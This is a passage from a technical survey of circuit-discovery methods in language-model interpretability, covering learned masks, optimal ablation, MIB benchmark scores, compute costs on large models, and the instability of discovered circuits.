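| Method | What has a gate | What a closed gate lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing | Individual weights | Zero |
| Desiderata-based component masking | Components, such as heads or neurons | The activation from a second prompt |
| Edge pruning | Connections | The value from an altered prompt |
| Uniform gradient sampling | Connections | A value from an altered prompt or a random one, a mean, or a learned constant |

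Subnetwork probing, which Cao, Sanh and Rush introduced in 2021, finds a set of weights that can perform a task such as labelling parts of speech. Conmy and colleagues later applied the same kind of training to whole components to compare it with ACDC. Edge pruning, by Bhaskar and colleagues (2024), puts the gates on connections between components, so it can keep an attention head and still drop most of its inputs.

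Desiderata-based component masking usually looks for a small group of components that makes the model give a target answer when the group's activations from one prompt replace those in another. This is close to the first search problem, finding a small group with a large effect. It roughly maximises v(S) − λ|S|, which gives {a, b, c} in the four-component example for any λ below 0.30.

A mask trained with that objective includes components that back each other up, because the output doesn't change until all of them do. Like ACDC, a mask trained only to preserve the behaviour leaves out backups, so it is a poor guide to which components to disable to switch the behaviour off.

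### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson also question what should replace a component's output when its gate is closed. They distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. One is the loss of the information the component carried, which the researcher wants to measure. The other, which they call spoofing, occurs when the replacement passes misleading information to later components, for example by making the model process the prompt as if it were a different one.

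Optimal ablation reduces spoofing by using the constant that does the least damage:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(x; do(Z = a)), M(x))].

Li and Janson replace a component's activation with a constant that is the same for every prompt, so it carries no information about any particular prompt. They start from the component's average activation and adjust it by gradient descent to reduce the loss. For the median attention head or MLP block in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task, the loss from this ablation was 33% of the loss from mean ablation and 11% of the loss from zero ablation.

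The best constants depend on which other connections are closed. ACDC would have to train new constants for every candidate circuit, which is impractical, whereas mask training can optimize the constants and the gates together.

Li and Janson tested these methods on GPT-2 small, using the name-completion and larger-year tasks. Uniform gradient sampling gave a lower loss than ACDC, EAP and HardConcrete masks at every circuit size and with all four kinds of replacement. One of its name-completion circuits had 385 connections and a divergence of 0.220 from the full model when the replacements came from altered prompts. The smallest ACDC circuit with a similar divergence had about twice as many connections. These results are good evidence that searching over many gates together can improve on removing connections one by one, though they cover only two narrow tasks in one small model.

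At 1,000 connections, the best name-completion circuit had a 62% lower loss with the constants from optimal ablation than with averages. Some improvement was certain, because the average is one of the constants the method could have chosen. The 32% improvement over values from altered prompts is more informative, because those values vary with the prompt and can pass on useful information.

The constants may also do part of the task. If every prompt calls for a two-digit number, a constant can help produce one whatever the year is, so the circuit can omit the components that normally do this. Mean ablation has the same weakness, but here training selects for helpful values. A circuit found this way could lack components needed for more varied text.

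### Where learned masks fail

The penalty determines which group is best. The next table shows the best mask in the four-component example if L is the squared change in output.

| Penalty λ | Components kept |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0025 | All four |
| 0.0025 to 0.0075 | {a, b, d} or {a, c, d} |
| 0.0075 to 0.0125 | {b, c} |
| 0.0125 to 0.4675 | {b} or {c} |
| Above 0.4675 | None |

If L is the absolute change instead, the result jumps from all four components to one as λ passes 0.05, and {b, c} is never the unique optimum. A researcher who trains a mask with a single penalty sees only one row of such a table and can't tell how small a change in the penalty would change the selected group. Training with many penalties traces the trade-off between size and loss, but can still miss groups that a fixed tolerance would find.

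Two rows also contain ties. The objective does not favour b over c, so the outcome depends on the starting values and the random draws during training. Two runs with different seeds could return different circuits that work equally well, and comparing several runs may reveal these alternatives.

Gradient descent can also stop at a group that is only locally best. Suppose training adjusts a mask to maximise v(S) − λ|S|, with λ = 0.10, and starts with nothing replaced. It replaces component a, whose slope of 0.30 exceeds the penalty, but not b or c, whose slopes are only 0.05. It therefore returns {a}, which scores 0.20, although the best group, {a, b, c}, scores 0.60. If b and c had both started more than a tenth of the way towards replacement, each would have raised the other's slope above the penalty, and training would have found the best group. Starting all gates halfway avoids the problem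 here, but for a behaviour with eleven backups, the gradient would still be close to zero until most of them were replaced.

Masks can also overfit. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections, so a mask over them trained on a few hundred prompts has far more gates than examples, and learned constants add more parameters. Mueller and colleagues warn that these methods need enough training data, and that methods based on pairs of prompts also need a suitable target for each pair. Testing the finished mask on new prompts, with every gate set to 0 or 1, shows whether it generalises beyond the training examples.

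Training time depends more on the number of steps than on the number of gates. Suppose that training takes 3,000 steps with 32 prompts each, and that each step takes as much compute as five forward passes per prompt. The total is equivalent to 480,000 forward passes, or eight minutes at 1,000 passes per second. Trying ten penalties with five seeds each would take almost seven hours. Gates on connections also need a lot of memory, because every component receives its own weighted sum of all earlier outputs, and the backward pass needs those outputs too.

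## Results and costs on large models

Most of the examples so far come from GPT-2 small, which has only about 117 million parameters. A larger model has more components, takes more computation per run, and may require more inputs for a stable result.

### Components, runs and inputs

The number of attention heads grows more slowly than the number of parameters. Llama-3.1-8B has 68 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but only seven times as many heads (1,024 compared with 144). The number of connections grows much faster than the number of heads, because each component can take input from every earlier one. If each head's query, key and value inputs count separately, GPT-2 small has about 32,000 connections and Llama-3.1-8B has about 1.6 million, 49 times as many.

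The computation for a forward pass grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Hardware that runs GPT-2 small 1,000 times a second would therefore run Llama-3.1-8B about 15 times a second. The table shows how long different searches would take on 100 prompts at these speeds. EAP-IG, the gradient method that scores every connection, needs the equivalent of about 17 forward passes with five steps, counting each backward pass as two forward passes.

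| Search | Passes per prompt, GPT-2 small | Time | Passes per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every head | 144 | 14 seconds | 1,024 | 2 hours |
| Every pair of heads | 10,296 | 17 minutes | 523,776 | 41 days |
| Every connection | 32,000 | 53 minutes | 1.6 million | 4 months |
| EAP-IG | 17 | 2 seconds | 17 | 2 minutes |

Testing every connection exactly takes more than 3,000 times as much computation in the larger model, while EAP-IG takes only 68 times as much.

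The number of prompts needed is harder to predict, and there seems to be no published measurement of how it depends on model size. One reason to expect an increase is that a larger model has more candidates that could look important by chance. If noise in the prompts gives each unimportant connection a 1 in 1,000 chance of looking important, there will be 32 false alarms in GPT-2 small and about 1,600 in Llama-3.1-8B. If the noise is normally distributed, using 1.8 times as many prompts reduces the Llama-3.1-8B figure to 32. This increase is small compared with the other two, but if real effects were also half as strong in the larger model, detecting them would multiply the number of prompts needed by a further four.

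### Large published runs

In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) trained a mask over the connections of CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 13 billion parameters. They used 32 H100 graphics processors and suggest running a fast gradient method first to reduce the work. Even their very sparse circuits for large models could have hundreds of connections, which makes them hard to interpret.

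Memory is a common obstacle for masks. In *MIB*, a benchmark for these search methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) couldn't fit uniform gradient sampling for their larger models on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, even with one prompt at a time. They also left out any method that took more than a week, so they have results from exact tests of every connection only for GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B and a small model they trained themselves.

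Researchers have run other searches on medium-sized models. *APP* (Andersen, Rudman and colleagues, 2025) tested heads in Qwen2.5-7B with exact interventions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ran ACDC, which removes connections one at a time, on Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The table gives a large published run for each kind of search, with the time or hardware where known, though larger runs may well exist.

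| Search | Model | What it searched | Time or hardware | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tests of every connection | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Connections | Under a week | Mueller and colleagues (benchmark, 2025) |
| Exact tests of heads | Qwen2.5-7B | 784 heads | – | Andersen and colleagues (2025) |
| Blocks and random subsets | Pythia-12B | Neurons and attention vectors | – | Kramár and colleagues (2024) |
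| Subsets with fitted interactions | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 96 heads at a time | 2.5 hours, one processor | Butler and colleagues (2025) |
| Adding components greedily | GPT-2 large | 720 heads | – | Vig and colleagues (2020) |
| Removing connections | Pythia-1.4B | Connections | – | Bayat Makou and colleagues (2026) |
| Gradient estimates | Pythia-12B | Neurons and attention vectors | – | Kramár and colleagues (2024) |
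| Learned mask | CodeLlama-13B | Connections | 32 H100 processors | Bhaskar and colleagues (2024) |
| Proofs of minimality | Digit classifier | 31 neurons | About 20 seconds per test | Hadad and colleagues (2026) |
| Ranking clusters by joint effect | No full run known | – | – | – |

Parameter counts can be misleading about a search's scale. Butler and colleagues worked with an 8-billion-parameter model, but each search covered fewer heads than GPT-2 small has. All the language models in the table date from 2024 or earlier.

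The earlier *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum et al., 2023) examined how a much larger model, the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, answers multiple-choice questions. Because it covers one capability in one model, it can't show how the cost or accuracy of a search changes with model size.

Many methods have had little testing outside small models. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, describe a software library with 13 search algorithms. They have tested six on the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, but have checked the other seven, including RelP, only on name completion in GPT-2.

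### Scoring circuits of every size

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) includes a track for circuit searches. It covers GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, and four tasks: name completion, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions. The colour questions state the answer in the prompt, so they test only whether the model can pick the right letter. MIB doesn't test every model on every task, because a circuit for a task the model can't do would mean little.

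Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare methods without choosing a circuit size, so they evaluate each method at many sizes:

1. The method gives every connection a score.
2. The benchmark keeps the top 0.1% of connections and replaces what all the others carry with values from an altered prompt.
3. It calculates the circuit's faithfulness, f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅)). Here m(C) is the circuit's logit difference, m(N) is the full model's, and m(∅) is what remains when everything has been replaced.
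4. It repeats this for larger circuits, up to half of all connections, and then for the full model.

If k is the proportion of connections in the circuit, the two final scores are

CPR = ∫ f dk and CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1. CPR, the circuit performance ratio, is higher when circuits do the task better. CMD, the circuit–model distance, is zero when circuits of every size match the full model.

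Leaving out a component that works against the behaviour can improve CPR but worsen CMD, as in the four-component example, where leaving out d raises f above 1. The effect can be large in real models. EAP-IG reached a CPR of 3.20 for name completion in Gemma-2-2B, so on average its circuits favoured the right name about three times as strongly as the full model did. A high CPR therefore doesn't mean that a circuit explains what the model normally does.

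Random scores give a CPR of about 0.25 and a CMD of about 0.75. A method gets these values if its circuits recover nothing until they contain half of the connections and f then rises in a straight line to 1, so a random half of the connections recovers almost nothing.

CMD is also a poor measure of how very small circuits perform, because sizes below 1% make up only a hundredth of the range. If circuits in Llama-3.1-8B failed completely with 8,000 connections (0.5%) and worked perfectly with 16,000 (1%), their CMD would still round to 0.01. Such a score shows that the method ranked the important connections near the top, but a person might still be unable to understand a circuit with thousands of connections.

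### Exact effects and cheap estimates

Exact interventions sometimes produce better circuits than estimates, but not always. The table gives the CMD, where lower is better, for the three cases with exact results. The last column comes from a small model that Mueller and colleagues trained to do name completion with a known circuit. It gives the probability that a connection inside that circuit outranks one outside it, so higher is better.

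| Method | Names, GPT-2 small | Names, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Colours, Qwen2.5-0.5B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, path through inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |

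In GPT-2 small, the estimates come very close to exact patching. In the other cases, they do much better than exact patching, which ranks the known circuit's connections below the others more often than not. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. They used fewer prompts for exact patching because it took so long, and the exact effect of replacing one connection alone may not predict the effect of replacing many together.

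The second reason can't be the whole explanation, because EAP also scores connections separately, but it could help explain EAP-IG's success. For the redundant pair in the earlier example, with the output x + y − xy, exact tests of single components and plain gradient scores both give zero. If x and y fall together from 1 to 0 along EAP-IG's path, the average slope for each is 0.5, so their scores add up to the true joint effect of 1. An estimate that is wrong about a component's separate effect can therefore be more useful for finding groups. In a real network, activations don't change together this neatly, so the scores would only partly capture the interaction.

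The version of EAP-IG that varies the inputs had the best average results across the benchmark. In Llama-3.1-8B, its CMD was 0.01 for names and 0.00 for arithmetic, but 0.14 for colours and 0.22 for the harder science questions. The methods that need little compute clearly beat random scores in that model, but there are no exact results for its connections, so it is unclear how much a better search could improve on them.

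Gradient scores for neurons usually did worse than scores for connections. The benchmark counts a neuron as a share of all its component's outgoing connections, so a circuit of neurons can't be as selective. One exception was the colour questions in Llama-3.1-8B, where neuron scores with integrated gradients had a CPR of 1.87, compared with 1.05 for EAP-IG.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, used the benchmark for a competition. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on three teams that entered a total of eight methods in the circuit track.

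Mondorf and colleagues combined existing methods by averaging the scores from EAP, both versions of EAP-IG and an edge-pruning mask whose training started from EAP-IG scores. For name completion in GPT-2 small, this gave a CPR of 2.43, compared with 2.30 for exact patching and 1.85 for EAP-IG. They submitted results only for GPT-2 small and Qwen2.5-0.5B, so it's unclear how well the combination works in models with billions of parameters.

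Nikankin and colleagues changed how the circuit is chosen from the scores. They found that some connections had positive EAP-IG scores on some samples of prompts and negative scores on others, so they resampled the training data and dropped the connections whose sign was unstable. They then used an integer linear program to build the circuit, filling a fixed share of it with the connections that had the highest positive scores and the rest with those that had the largest absolute scores. For name completion in Llama-3.1-8B, their method's CPR was 2.39, compared with 2.08 for EAP-IG. On the colour questions in the same model, though, its CMD was 0.45, far worse than plain EAP's 0.09.

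Brunello and colleagues scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single connections. A path is a group of connections, so scoring paths comes closer to measuring joint effects. The method worked well for name completion in GPT-2 small, with a CPR of 2.24, but reached only 0.35 in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner and that the best method depends on the score. They didn't compare running times. Small differences between the teams' circuits and the baselines may be unreliable, because the circuits were run on private test data, while the baseline figures in the tables match the benchmark paper's public-test figures. The public leaderboard stayed open after the competition.

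### Screening before exact tests

Kramár and colleagues used low-compute estimates to choose which components to test exactly. Andersen and colleagues applied the same idea to path patching, which measures what one component contributes through its direct route to another. The search first tests every head's route to the output. It keeps the heads whose effect differs from the average by at least a set number of standard deviations, tests which earlier heads influence those, and repeats this step back through the network.

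Their method, Accelerated Path Patching, puts a screen in front of this search:

1. Score every head with FLAP, a method for making models smaller that uses the size of a head's weights and activations. Keep the high scorers.
2. Score every head again, this time using the difference between its activations on the normal and altered prompts.
3. Merge the two lists.
4. Run path patching on the merged list only.

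The second score identifies heads that respond to what the task is about. It is close to zero for a head that behaves the same way on both prompts, such as one that always attends to the previous token. That head may still be necessary for the task, and the first score can keep it on the list.

Andersen and colleagues tested screening heads before path patching on five tasks in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 large, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-7B. The screen removed 56% of the heads on average, and the search took 60% to 93% less time. In the two larger models, the search needed 4 to 15 times less computation. The saving can exceed 56% because path patching tests pairs of heads, and keeping 44% of the heads leaves only about 19% of the pairs.

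The screened search found somewhat different circuits, as these results for Qwen2.5-7B show. Performance is the percentage of the model's logit difference that the circuit restores.

| Task | Full search: heads | Performance | Screened search: heads | Performance | Full circuit's heads recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name completion | 121 | 61% | 137 | 62% | 74% |
| Larger year | 34 | 79% | 62 | 79% | 68% |
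| Gendered pronouns | 125 | 69% | 126 | 77% | 48% |
| Repeated names | 10 | 68% | 6 | 65% | 40% |
| Python documentation | 101 | 59% | 79 | 49% | 60% |

For repeated names, the two circuits share only four heads but perform almost equally well, so low overlap doesn't mean that the screened search failed. In GPT-2 large, it found a pronoun circuit of 23 heads that outperformed the full search's circuit of 73. But screening reduced performance on name completion in the same model, from 93% with 193 heads to 68% with 92.

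The exact tests run only on heads that pass the screen, so they can't find any head that the screen discards. They could also miss components like b and c in the four-component example, which could pass the screen because their activations change, because path patching measures each component separately.

### Different circuits for the same behaviour

If two samples of prompts produce different circuits, the model may be using different mechanisms, or the search may be selecting among equivalent ones. To distinguish these possibilities, Bayat Makou and colleagues gave Pythia models a sequence such as A B C D, followed later by A B C, which the model should continue with D. They kept the task the same but drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control sample that followed the tokens' natural frequencies. They ran ACDC three times for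 each of these five conditions in each of five models, producing 75 circuits.

Circuits from different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. However, the connections found in only one band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the connections shared by most bands were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between bands also worked. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this misleading appearance of specialisation "phantom specialization".

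Repeated runs within one band also gave different circuits that worked equally well. This is consistent with how ACDC works. When two connections can replace each other, ACDC keeps only one, and a slight change in the prompts can affect which one it keeps. Complete enumeration had already found several valid circuits in tiny networks, but these models have up to 1.4 billion parameters.

To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to use one of two rules depending on a cue. The tests detected differences in both the structure and function of the circuits. On the copying task, the tests could have missed an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. The researchers also didn't look for specialisation at particular token positions or among features inside a component. A smaller experiment on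 subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

How a circuit is tested can hide these differences. Suppose ACDC selects one of a head's 500 outgoing connections. An edge-level test keeps only that connection, while a source-level test keeps all 500. Source-level tests raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points. They can reasonably support claims about which heads matter, as in Accelerated Path Patching, but not claims about which connections matter. Seth and colleagues also cite earlier work in which changing the replacement value reversed the ranking of search methods.

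Sun's study of addition in Gemma-2-2B shows why differences between circuits are hard to interpret. The 64 kinds of addition problem formed about five families when the rankings of their connections had to correlate at 0.6 or more. They formed a single family at a threshold of 0.4, and each kind formed its own family as the threshold approached 1. Accuracy also varied between families, which suggests that some of the differences are real, but correlations between rankings can't establish this. A stronger test would run the circuit from one family on another family's problems, as Bayat Makou and colleagues did with token frequencies.

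The evidence on gradient scores is also mixed. Seth and colleagues describe EAP and EAP-IG as highly stable when the prompts are resampled, whereas Nikankin and colleagues found connections whose scores changed sign. Both could be right if, in a circuit with thousands of connections, the strongest ones stay in place and the weaker ones vary.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running a search several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This removes connections that a run kept by chance, but it can also remove necessary ones. If a circuit needs only one of three connections and each of three runs keeps a different one, none of them appears in most runs, so the majority circuit lacks all three. The shared core worked well in their copying task, so this evidently wasn't a serious problem there.

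### Joint effects in large models

The gradient results for Llama-3.1-8B and Pythia-12B and the rankings in Gemma-2-2B come from scoring components or connections separately. Path patching in Qwen2.5-7B also tests one head at a time. Researchers often then test the resulting circuit as a whole, as MIB does by replacing everything outside the circuit in the same run. Such a test can show that a circuit fails, but not that the search missed a better one.

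Two of the large runs use joint effects during the search. Edge pruning adjusts many connections together in CodeLlama-13B, and Butler and colleagues fitted their equation to the effects of removing random sets of heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Neither run clusters the components first. Researchers also intervene on supernodes, which are groups of features, in language models, but they group the features by apparent role and don't rank all the groups by effect.

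No published study seems to have ranked clusters by joint effect in a model of this size, though doing so is computationally feasible, at least for heads. Agglomerative clustering of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B would give 2,047 clusters, counting single heads and the whole set. Testing all of them on 100 prompts would take about four hours at 15 passes per second.
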